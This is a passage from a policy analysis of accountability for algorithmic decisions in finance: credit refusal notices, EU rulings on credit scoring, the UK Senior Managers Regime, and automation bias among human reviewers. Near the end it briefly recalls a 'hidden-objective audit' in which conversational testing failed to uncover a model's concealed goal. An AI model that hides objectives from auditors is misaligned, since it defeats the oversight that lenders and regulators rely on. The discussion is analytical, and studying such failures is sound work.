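Clearing members can still exploit a margin model. In September 2018 a Norwegian power trader, Einar Aas, defaulted at Nasdaq Clearing after betting that the gap between Nordic and German electricity prices would narrow. The gap widened sharply, and his loss exceeded his collateral by about €114 million. Other members' contributions to the default fund covered most of the shortfall. Even if Aas was not gaming the model, a member that found a similar weakness could exploit it deliberately. Clearing houses can guard against this by charging extra for large or concentrated positions and by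 watching for members whose margin looks low for the risks they are taking. Other members have a reason to want these checks because they share the losses.

### When every firm follows one model

Publishing a model can be dangerous even if nobody tries to cheat. Barr warned of a "model monoculture", in which banks stop developing their own views of risk and manage their business around the Federal Reserve's models. Aiken and colleagues listed the same danger among the proposal's drawbacks, and added that risks could build up in areas where the test is lenient.

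Suppose there are 20 banks, and each risk model has a 10% chance of badly underestimating the danger of a certain type of loan. If each bank relies on its own independent model, an average of two banks will make the mistake, and the chance that ten or more will is less than one in 100,000. If all 20 rely on the same model, the average is still two, but there is a 10% chance that they all make the mistake and a 90% chance that none do. A financial system can usually cope with two troubled banks, but not with 20 all trying to sell the same loans.

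American banks had a similar incentive before 2008. Under capital rules adopted in 2001, most home mortgages carried a risk weight of 50%, but AAA-rated slices of mortgage-backed debt carried only 20%. With a minimum capital ratio of 8%, $100 million of mortgages required $4 million of capital, while the same amount of AAA mortgage debt required $1.6 million. Every bank could see the advantage, and many large banks held these securities when their prices collapsed. Because the rules used credit ratings to set risk weights, the rating agencies' mistakes carried over into the banks' capital requirements.

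Keeping the stress-test models secret would only partly prevent herding, because every large bank would still face the same test. In *Stress Tests and Small Business Lending* (2020), Kristle Cortés and colleagues found that the banks most affected by the tests moved their small-business lending away from riskier markets. The banks did this years before the Federal Reserve published its coefficients. Total lending to small businesses did not fall, since other banks made up the difference.

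The Federal Reserve can reduce the danger by testing banks against several scenarios and by requiring them to maintain their own models. It already runs extra scenarios that do not affect capital requirements, including one with high inflation during a recession and others in which large non-bank firms fail. It could also compare the banks' lending each year to see whether they are all moving into the same assets. This comparison requires good loan records whether or not the models are public.

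## What does a person refused credit need to be told?

A person refused a credit card usually has only the lender's letter to go on, whereas a bank that disagrees with its stress test result has analysts and lawyers to dispute it. The lender may keep a perfect log of the decision, but applicants cannot use it to contest the refusal if they never see it. Refused applicants therefore have the strongest claim to disclosure, and American and European law both entitle them to some.

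### What American lenders must put in the letter

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending, and since 1976 it has also required lenders to give reasons when they refuse someone credit. Under Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules, a lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to send the applicant an adverse-action notice. The notice must either state the lender's specific reasons or explain how to get them. The duty also applies when a lender closes an account, worsens its terms or refuses to raise a credit limit.

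A lender cannot simply tell applicants that they missed the pass mark or fell short of its internal standards. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer lending, explains what is required in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, however odd they look. A lender that marked someone down for an old car must write "age of automobile", but it need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough, even if the problem was that the applicant had moved too recently. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

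If an application passes automated scoring but a loan officer then refuses it, the reasons given to the applicant must come from the officer's review. If the score is neither a clear pass nor a clear fail and the officer decides, the reasons must come from both the score and the review.

A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, covers information from outside the lender. A lender that relied on a credit report must identify the agency that supplied it. The lender must also disclose any credit score it used and up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if one of them is the number of recent enquiries. The applicant can get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors. The lender must still give the reasons ECOA requires, because the key factors explain only the score, and the lender may have refused the loan over something else, such as income.

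### How a lender turns a score into reasons

The commentary describes two acceptable ways to pick the reasons. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average, and the factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. One method uses the average for applicants who only just passed, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

The two methods can rank the reasons differently. In the three-factor scorecard described earlier, the pass mark is 590, and the applicant scored 575 with one missed payment, 40% of the card limit in use and a seven-year-old account. Suppose four-fifths of the people who just pass also have one missed payment and an old account but use little of their card limit, while the rest have no missed payments, moderate card use and a newer account. The averages for all applicants are invented.

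| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 20 | 28 | 8 | 45 | 25 |
| Card limit in use | 25 | 41 | 16 | 31 | 6 |
| Age of oldest account | 30 | 26 | None | 22 | None |

The first method lists card use first, and the second lists missed payments first. The first list is more useful because the applicant can reduce card use this month but has to wait up to two years for a missed payment to stop counting. Both factors would appear in either letter when there are only two shortfalls, but if there were 20 factors and room for four, the choice of method could determine which ones the applicant is told about.

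When nobody can read a model directly, lenders usually calculate the reasons for a refusal with Shapley values or a similar method. They still have to choose a comparison group. The commentary allows any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of the two it describes.

### What survives of the federal guidance

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) told lenders whose models were too complex to explain that the duty to give specific reasons applied whatever technology they used. They could not use a model that prevented them from giving accurate reasons. A footnote added that explanation methods only approximate a model, so lenders had to be able to check that the approximation was accurate. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) told lenders not to tick the nearest item on the CFPB's sample checklist when the real reason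 was not listed.

The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. In its notice in the Federal Register (2025), it gave the general reasons that it wanted to issue guidance only where doing so was necessary and would reduce the burden on firms, and that it was cutting back its enforcement. The notice contains no objection to the reasoning in either circular.

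Most of the circulars' substance survives because they mainly quoted binding rules. Regulation B still requires specific reasons, and the commentary requires them to be accurate. A separate comment on the sample forms covers the point about ticking the nearest item. The CFPB amended Regulation B again in April 2026, but none of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary, is to the notice rules.

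Lenders no longer have the CFPB's explicit warning about explanation software. A lender that gives inaccurate reasons for refusing credit is still breaking the law, but the CFPB is less likely to pursue it. Other federal regulators, state authorities and the applicants themselves can still pursue the lender.

### When a score is itself a decision in Europe

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people extra rights when a computer alone makes a significant decision about them. They can contest the decision, ask for a human to intervene, and obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". Credit agencies argued that these rights did not apply to them, because they only supplied scores and the banks made the decisions.

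The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. A woman who could not get a loan asked SCHUFA for her data. It told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret.

The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. That test was met because the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. The Court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would owe no explanation, and the bank could not give one because it generally didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

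The ruling also affects whether such decisions are lawful, because the GDPR prohibits them unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

The Court did not define how strongly a lender must rely on a score. The score is probably the decision if loan officers overturn two low scores in every 100, but probably not if they overturn 30. The lender's log of overrides would be the best evidence of which is true, so an applicant may need that log to establish a right to an explanation.

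### What Dun & Bradstreet had to explain

The next case was about what the explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked why, the agency said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it showed her indicated very good credit, which did not fit the refusal.

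A Viennese court appointed an expert, who wanted the agency to hand over a great deal:

- the personal data it had used;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value it had given her on each factor;
- the ranges within which different data received the same value;
- a list of scores from the same rule over a full year, so that she could check the answer.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU instead confirmed a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard, because most people could not understand them. An agency can't use the complexity of its model as an excuse for not explaining. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency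 had used one calculation for the phone company and shown the customer another, it also had to explain the difference.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret, but the Court ruled that such a blanket exclusion is incompatible with the GDPR. An agency that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

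Under the ruling, the customer gets an account they can follow, and an official can examine the formula if the agency objects to releasing it. This division seems sensible, but it depends on the authority having staff who can check the explanation against the model. The customer in this case had won a final order in October 2019 and was still trying to enforce it more than five years later.

### Decisions in which a person also takes part

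The GDPR rights are weaker when a loan officer actually makes the decision. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act partly fills this gap. It covers decisions based on the output of most of the Act's high-risk systems, including credit scoring, even if the decision isn't fully automated. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the lender to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

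The right applies only where EU law does not already provide one. It also covers only high-risk systems, so loan applicants probably can't rely on it until the postponed rules start in December 2027. Many borrowers should get similar protection sooner under the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026. It lets consumers ask for an explanation and a human review when a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing.

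### One refusal explained four ways

Suppose the applicant who scored 575 owes $2,000 on a card with a $5,000 limit and has never missed a payment. The credit agency has confused the applicant with someone who has a similar name, and has put that person's missed payment on the applicant's file. With the right data, the score would be 615, above the pass mark of 590.

| What the lender sends | What the applicant can check | What they can correct or challenge | What stays hidden |
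|---|---|---|---|
| **Full scorecard** | What their own facts should score | The weights, or a result that doesn't match their own calculation | The data the lender used |
| **Ranked reasons:** missed payments, then card use | Whether each factor is true of them | The false missed payment, through the credit agency | How much each factor mattered |
| **Counterfactual:** "approved if you owed $501 less on your card" | Whether they can afford the change | Very little | The false missed payment |
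| **Decision record:** data and sources, model version, score, pass mark, any override | Every input, and whether the lender applied its own pass mark | The false entry at its source, or a departure from the lender's own rules | Whether the rule is a good one |

The full scorecard is useful to the applicant because it has only three lines. Applying it to their own facts, the applicant gets 615. If the lender also disclosed its score of 575, the applicant could see that the 40-point gap is exactly the deduction for one missed payment. If the model were 500 decision trees, the applicant would need an expert to use the formula, and publishing it would invite gaming.

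The counterfactual is the least helpful explanation here, even though it is true. Owing $501 less would bring card use just below 30% and the score to 595. The applicant might repay the money, get the card and never discover the error, which would count against them with the next lender.

Counterfactual explanations became popular after Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed them in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2018) as a way to help people without disclosing the model. The software looks for the smallest change that would reverse the decision. If x is the applicant's data and s is the scoring rule, it finds the altered data x′ that

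minimise distance(x, x′), subject to s(x′) ≥ 590

Someone has to define the distance between the applicant's record and one that would be approved, for example by deciding whether repaying $501 is a smaller change than having one fewer missed payment, which the applicant cannot bring about. Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan object in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020) that a lender rarely knows which changes are easy for a particular person. An applicant might cut card use by taking on debt elsewhere, or reduce their working hours to study and lose income. The lender also chooses which of many true counterfactuals to send, and may have changed its rule by the time the applicant has done what it suggested.

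Errors in credit data are common enough to matter. In a 2013 US Federal Trade Commission study, 1,001 people checked their credit reports with expert help. About one in five got an agency to correct at least one report, and about one in 20 saw a score change by more than 25 points. This is a good argument for sending refused applicants the data as well as the reasons. The GDPR already entitles Europeans to a copy of their data, separately from any explanation, so the CJEU's acceptance of counterfactuals is less worrying.

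Colorado will require something similar from 1 January 2027, when banks must show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or account and give them a way to correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). The state has since adopted rules that expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). Colorado applicants will therefore see the most useful part of the decision record, and lenders will not have to reveal their formulas.

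### Are the explanations accurate, and can people use them?

A list of reasons helps only if it is true. FinRegLab, an American nonprofit that tests financial technology, worked with Stanford researchers Blattner and Spiess to examine the software lenders use to produce such lists. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023) evaluated tools from seven companies and several open-source tools on credit models of varying complexity. In one kind of test, the researchers altered the factors a tool had named and measured how much the model's prediction changed.

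Some of the explanation tools reliably identified important factors, even for complex models. Others did less well, none was best for every purpose, and the results depended on how people set the tools up. So a lender can use a complex model and still give accurate reasons, but buying explanation software doesn't guarantee accurate ones.

Studies of whether people can use explanations are less encouraging. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments with 3,800 people who estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Those who saw how a simple model worked were better at predicting its estimates. But seeing a model's workings made people worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information.

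Greta Warren, Mark Keane and Ruth Byrne tested counterfactuals on 127 people in *Features of Explainability* (2022). Participants tried to predict whether a simple program would judge someone to be over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Counterfactuals helped more than no explanation, but no more than ordinary statements of cause. Yet people found the counterfactuals more satisfying and trusted them more. A lender that surveys its customers could easily mistake that satisfaction for understanding. Neither experiment involved refused borrowers, who have a stronger motive to work out what went wrong but may know less about credit.

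In June 2020 Goldman Sachs and Apple began inviting people they had turned down for the Apple Card, a credit card, to join a programme called Path to Apple Card. It gave each person steps to follow, such as paying off overdue balances, and promised approval to those who completed them, which an ordinary counterfactual doesn't do. By March 2021 more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had received a card, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). The regulator reported that nearly a third of applicants were on course for approval within weeks. There was no comparison group, so some of these people might have qualified anyway.

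### A question that individual reasons could not answer

The companies launched that programme while New York was investigating the card for sex discrimination. In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Customer service could not explain the difference. An Apple co-founder reported a similar experience. Within days, Goldman Sachs, which made the credit decisions, reviewed both couples' files and raised the women's limits to match their husbands'.

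The regulator asked the bank to explain its decision for each person who had complained. The bank could do so every time, citing lawful factors such as income, debts, missed payments and credit score. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit histories. For example, one might be named on the mortgage while the other had a single credit card.

These answers could not show whether the bank treated women worse in general. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women have equally good credit, and the bank approves 700 of the men and 650 of the women. Each of the 350 refused women could receive a list of reasons that accurately describes her own file.

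To look for such a gap, the regulator obtained the bank's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants and used regression to estimate whether sex still predicted the outcome after allowing for differences in credit characteristics. The regulator found that women and men with equivalent characteristics had similar outcomes, and it found no evidence of unlawful discrimination. The large sample matters because chance alone could produce a gap of up to about four percentage points between equally treated groups in the imaginary example, but would rarely produce one of more than about 0.3 points with 200,000 people in each group.

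The report does not give the size of any remaining difference, so outsiders cannot check how close "similar" was. Allowing for credit history also treats a wife's thinner file as a legitimate difference, even if it is thinner because the couple put the mortgage in the husband's name. The regulator warned that its findings did not prove access to credit was equal.

It still criticised the bank for explaining too little to customers. American law required reasons for a refusal but not for a low limit on a new card, so many of the people who complained had no right to an explanation. The bank had also made new cardholders wait six months before they could seek a higher limit, a rule it dropped after the complaints. Giving reasons promptly would probably have prevented much of the anger, but testing the accusation required the records.

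Federal officials are now less likely to run that kind of test. The CFPB's 2026 changes to Regulation B removed the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral policy that disproportionately harmed a protected group. The bureau had already stopped using the effects test and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Such evidence is hard to find in a model that never receives an applicant's sex or race. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group sued over the changes on 29 October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). The new rule has been in force since 21 July 2026, so for now that testing is mostly left to states with their own fair-lending laws.

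## Does naming a responsible person work?

When public officials test lenders' models less often, it matters more whether someone inside the lender has a reason to test them. British law makes named managers personally answerable for parts of a firm, which is meant to give them that reason. A narrower American rule requires a broker's chief executive to certify the firm's trading controls every year. Neither duty expressly requires the person to understand how a model turns inputs into outputs.

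### The Senior Managers Regime

After the 2008 crisis, British regulators found it hard to punish executives, because large banks had spread responsibility across committees. In 2013 a parliamentary commission complained of an "accountability firewall" between senior bankers and misconduct below them. The Senior Managers Regime was the response. It began for banks in 2016, according to the Bank of England, and regulators later extended it to insurers and most other financial firms.

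Each firm must allocate its key responsibilities to senior managers, whom a regulator must approve. A statement of responsibilities records what each manager answers for. The rulebook prescribes some entries, such as outsourcing, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that none is for AI. It adds that widespread use of AI could involve several managers' duties at once, since one may answer for credit applications, another for insurance claims and another for complaints.

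To hold a manager liable under the main statutory duty, the regulator must prove three things:

1. The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
2. The manager was responsible at the time for the activity in which the firm broke it.
3. The manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop the breach.

Parliament originally put the burden of proof on managers, who would have had to prove they had taken reasonable steps. The government dropped that version before it took effect. Regulators can also use a separate conduct rule that requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure their part of the business complies with regulation.

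A bank's affordability model might underestimate the living costs of large families, so that the bank lends to people who cannot repay. Loan records could establish the breach, and the statement of responsibilities would identify the head of consumer lending as the manager responsible. The third element needs evidence about what that manager did. If default figures arrived every month, emails in which the manager queried a rise in March are a defence, but figures that nobody opened help the regulator. The FCA says it judges managers by what a competent person would have done at the time, without hindsight.

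### A certificate signed once a year

The American rule is the SEC's market access rule of 2010, which applies to brokers that send orders directly to an exchange or let clients do so. The chief executive must certify each year that the broker's risk controls comply with the rule and that the broker has reviewed them. The rule makes clear who must sign, and it forces the firm to look at its controls on a known date.

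A responsible person's sign-off can also become a formality. Knight Capital's chief executive signed a certificate in 2012, before the firm's trading loss that August. The SEC found the certificate defective because it stated only that Knight had processes for complying with the rule, not that its controls complied. The SEC fined the firm and brought no charge against the chief executive. A properly worded certificate might have prompted a closer look at the controls, but it would still have described them as they were months before the technician missed the eighth server. The British duty is continuous, so a manager who approved good controls in March must still respond to a warning in July.

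### The fine over TSB's failed migration

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved to a new computer system over a weekend in April 2018. The data transferred intact, but online, telephone and mobile banking failed, all 550 branches had problems, and some problems lasted for months. TSB had hired SABIS, the technology arm of its Spanish parent, to build and run the system, and SABIS relied on suppliers of its own. Nearly five years later, the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 under the conduct rule, reduced from £116,600 because he settled.

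Much of the case concerned a letter that SABIS wrote seventeen days before the new system went live, saying that it was confident of being ready, although some tests were unfinished. The letter cited assurances, some with caveats, that SABIS had received or expected from its own suppliers. Abarca vouched for the letter in a single paragraph, and the board's papers did not include the letter itself. The PRA found that the assurances were partly "forward looking statements of good intention or expectation" and that Abarca had not checked whether SABIS had examined its suppliers' assurances critically. He had also failed to have SABIS's abilities formally reassessed after earlier, smaller transfers ran into problems.

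The PRA penalised Abarca for accepting a supplier's word, not for failing to spot the errors in configuration, capacity and code that directly caused the breakdown. He had previously run SABIS's Spanish company, so he knew this supplier far better than most buyers know theirs. The PRA also acknowledged that he had been instrumental in postponing the move from November 2017, which suggests that one prudent decision doesn't fulfil the duty.

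According to Doyle Clayton's *PRA fines the former Chief Information Officer of TSB Bank*, the outcome confirms the importance of statements of responsibilities. Abarca's statement made him responsible for designing and managing the migration. He and another senior manager split responsibility for outsourcing, but his part included the SABIS relationship, so he could not easily argue that someone else was responsible for it.

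Such cases are rare. The regime was seven years old when the PRA announced the fine, the subject of *First SMCR enforcement decision for failure to take "reasonable steps"* (2023) by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. Regulators had fined the chief executive of Barclays in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower, but that case was about the executive's own behaviour, not the supervision of a system. They fined Citigroup over its basket trade without announcing a penalty against any of its managers.

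The small number of enforcement cases could mean that the threat of penalties deters misconduct or that managers have little to fear. In a PRA evaluation published in 2020, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on behaviour. Firms have a reason to give their supervisor that answer, so the survey is weak evidence. Slow enforcement weakens the threat, since an executive may have changed jobs twice before a penalty arrives.

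### The person who approves each decision

A senior manager who is responsible for a lending system may never see an individual application. The "human in the loop" is a different person, usually a more junior employee who checks the system's decisions before they take effect. A firm can name a responsible manager without having anyone check individual decisions, and vice versa.

| | Senior manager | Certifying chief executive | Reviewer |
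|---|---|---|---|
| **Answers for** | Part of the business and the systems in it | The broker's market-access controls | One loan, claim or order at a time |
| **When** | Continuously | Once a year | Before each decision takes effect |
| **Likely failure** | Accepts assurances without testing them | Signs without looking | Approves nearly everything |

A reviewer can make a good system worse. Suppose a model makes 1,000 loan decisions a day and gets 30 wrong. The reviewer catches 40% of the errors, or 12, and leaves 18. But the reviewer also overturns 2% of the 970 correct decisions, which adds 19 new errors and brings the total to 37. If p is the share of decisions the model gets wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and f the share of correct decisions that the reviewer overturns, review reduces the number of errors only if

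pc > (1 − p)f

In this example, f has to be below about 1.2%. If the model improves to ten errors a day, f has to be below 0.4%, so a better model's decisions are harder for a reviewer to improve. The calculation treats all errors as equally serious, but stopping one disastrous loan may outweigh many small mistakes. Even so, one person reviewing 1,000 decisions in eight hours has about 29 seconds for each.

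### Do reviewers catch the errors?

Psychologists have known for decades that people check less when a machine is helping. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. Students without an automated aid responded correctly to 97% of a set of events, compared with 59% for students whose aid failed to flag the same events. Expertise reduces this effect but does not eliminate it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read breast scans with suggestions that they believed came from AI. The most experienced group was right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong, compared with 80% and 20% for the least experienced group.

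*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) reports the most relevant recent experiment. Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre recruited 1,400 banking and personnel professionals in Italy and Germany to make lending or hiring choices with advice from AI. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the advice.

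Training does not seem to solve the problem. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had already taken a course on AI diagnosed written cases with a language model's help. Those who received only sound advice scored about 85%, and those who received some deliberately wrong advice scored about 73%. Task design also matters. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check AI suggestions in a labelling task. Participants who had to correct each error they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag it. Bank staff may likewise accept more wrong decisions if they have to fill in a long form for every override.

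Evidence from real workplaces is more mixed. A child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, once displayed wrong risk scores because of a fault. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that call workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. The workers also had other information, including what the caller had just told them. A loan officer who sees only the score and the data that produced it has much less information to judge it by. Judges deciding on bail also know things the algorithm does not, yet Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) estimated that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while 10% did better.

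People who approve an AI agent's actions one by one may stop doing so. Anthropic reported in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that new users of its coding agent let it run without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving steps to watching for trouble, which may be sensible for code that they can test afterwards but is riskier for a payment that nobody can reverse.

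Executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) drew a similar conclusion in May 2026, suggesting that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop (Alexander, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, 2026). The FSB accordingly addressed its 12 draft practices, published a few weeks later, to senior managers (Investment Week, *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions*, 2026). The evidence supports the officials on routine approvals, but it doesn't justify removing reviewers who have information the model lacks and enough time to use it.

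A manager can find out which kind of reviewer the firm has by asking staff to slip files with known errors into the queue and count how many the reviewers stop. If they stop 20 out of 50, the approval step catches roughly 40% of such errors, and the manager can decide whether to give reviewers fewer cases, give them better information, or stop relying on them.

### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued that the nearest human operator can take the blame for a system they barely controlled. She calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they protect the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the people inside.

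This is a serious objection to relying on junior reviewers. A clerk with 29 seconds per loan cannot control the model, the workload or the information on the screen, but the clerk's initials are on the approval. The objection is weaker when the responsible person is a senior manager, who can usually refuse to launch a system, pay for tests or hire more staff. The reasonable-steps test also gives senior managers a defence that strict liability would not. A manager whose predecessor signed a ten-year contract for an opaque system may have less control than the statement of responsibilities suggests. Few cases have been decided, so it is unclear how far the test protects that manager.

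Supporters of personal liability reply that it makes managers demand the controls they would otherwise lack. Some historical evidence for this comes from *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), a study of New England banks between 1867 and 1880 by Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran. New laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, so bankers who married after the change had less family wealth at stake if their bank failed. Their banks borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more capital in the depression of the 1870s. Managers in the study were liable for their bank's debts whether or not they were at fault, a stronger incentive than a rare fine for poor supervision.

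In a second experiment, *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer of the errors that come from trusting an automated aid. Making students accountable for other parts of the task did not have the same benefit. A bank that rewards reviewers for clearing the queue is therefore unlikely to get careful checking, even if it holds a senior manager responsible.

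### What the Mills Review found

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, one of the FCA's executive directors, how AI could change retail finance by 2030. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) drew on 140 written submissions and concluded in July that the Senior Managers Regime should stay. No firm argued for changing the regime's model of accountability. Firms have their own reasons to prefer a familiar regime to new rules on AI, but the review also gives a good argument for keeping it. A firm racing to deploy AI might treat fines as a cost of growth, but that is harder for an executive who is personally accountable.

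Mills sorted uses of AI by the role left to people. The loan examples below are illustrations.

| Human role | In lending | How the regime copes |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator** | An officer has AI summarise bank statements | Works well |
| **Collaborator** | The officer and the AI assess the application together | Works well |
| **Consultant** | AI recommends and the officer decides | Works well, but the officer may need to challenge the output |
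| **Approver** | AI prepares the loan and the officer authorises it | Accountability is clear, but oversight is harder |
| **Observer** | AI lends within limits while staff watch the results | Meaningful control is hard to prove |

Mills wrote that in the last case accountability "remains clear but harder to exercise". The statement of responsibilities still names the manager, but when a model drifts or depends on several suppliers, it is hard to show what the manager could have done. Mills recommended that the FCA track how far firms move towards the approver and observer roles, clarify what reasonable steps involve, and expect firms to keep testing systems after launch.

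The experiments suggest that the difficulty starts earlier than Mills supposed. Like the consultant, the bankers in the European study made the final decision after an AI gave a recommendation, and they still accepted discriminatory advice. The regime can still work, but only if senior managers measure how much bad advice their staff catch instead of assuming that staff decide independently of the AI.

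In *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*, Skadden lawyers (Kirk, Toms and colleagues) similarly advised that merely asserting that a person is in the loop is unlikely to satisfy the regime. They said firms should write down what that person does, when they can intervene and whom they alert. They also cautioned that the Mills Review is about retail services, so its conclusions do not carry over directly to firms that mainly trade in wholesale markets.

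### Guidance without a definition

Mills left "reasonable steps" undefined, and the law firm CMS, in its summary *The Mills Review*, doesn't expect the forthcoming reforms of the regime to define it. A committee of MPs had already asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of 2026, including on how much assurance senior managers need. Industry was divided about how much guidance it wanted. TheCityUK, which represents financial firms, asked for clarity where supply chains include unregulated technology companies, but some of its members feared that examples would come to be treated as rules.

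The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, gives examples of good and poor practice that the regulator drew from its supervision, talks with firms and testing programmes. According to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, the examples cover governance and accountability, operational resilience, and the treatment of customers. In Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*, an actuary at the consultancy Broadstone welcomed them as a reminder that firms need clear accountability and proper controls.

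David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, was less satisfied, saying that the findings shed little light on what the regulator expects (Rundle, 2026, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*). This matters more if penalties are coming, and lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* warned of enforcement over failings that the FCA had detected at more than 200 firms. Examples can show a manager what other firms do well, but they don't establish how much is enough. But a manager could complete a fixed checklist and still ignore a danger that it left out. The FCA's chair defended the present approach in July, saying that relying on the regime had been "critical" to keeping pace with AI.

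In November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. The personal duty still applies only to managers at regulated firms. An engineer who changes a model at an AI company has no statement of responsibilities, even if 50 banks use the model to assess loans.

### Answering for a vendor's model

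A manager can take reasonable steps to oversee a model whose internals nobody in the firm can inspect, if the firm can test the model and limit its use. Kirk and colleagues stress that firms are responsible for outcomes whoever built the model. O'Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* that the FCA also warned of "overreliance" on AI providers in its October publication.

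The TSB case is the closest precedent, although it involved a banking platform and not an AI model. The PRA faulted Abarca for accepting assurances without enough investigation or challenge. He could have investigated and challenged them without reading SABIS's code, by asking which tests were complete, who had seen the results and what the suppliers' caveats meant. In its 2023 standards for banks' models, the PRA similarly expects a bank to satisfy itself that a vendor's model has been properly validated, and to check the model's performance against the bank's own outcomes.

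For example, a vendor might state that borrowers who pass its credit model default at a rate of 3%. The bank runs the model on 4,000 of its own past borrowers, from a period the vendor could not have trained on. Of the 2,500 who pass, 150 had defaulted, or 6%. The manager has learned that the vendor's figure does not hold for this bank's customers, without seeing the model's weights. The test is imperfect because it leaves out everyone the bank refused, but a manager who ran it would have a much better answer for a regulator than one who only kept the vendor's brochure on file.

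Such a test would miss some faults. In the hidden-objective audit described earlier, for example, the team that could only converse with the model did not find the problem. A manager worried about that kind of fault can ask the vendor to give an independent examiner access, but a small lender may have no power to insist. What is reasonable depends on the manager's position, so a regulator could hardly expect that lender to obtain a large AI company's weights. It could expect the manager not to use the model for decisions that the firm had no other way to check.

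## Which approach keeps working when the system changes?

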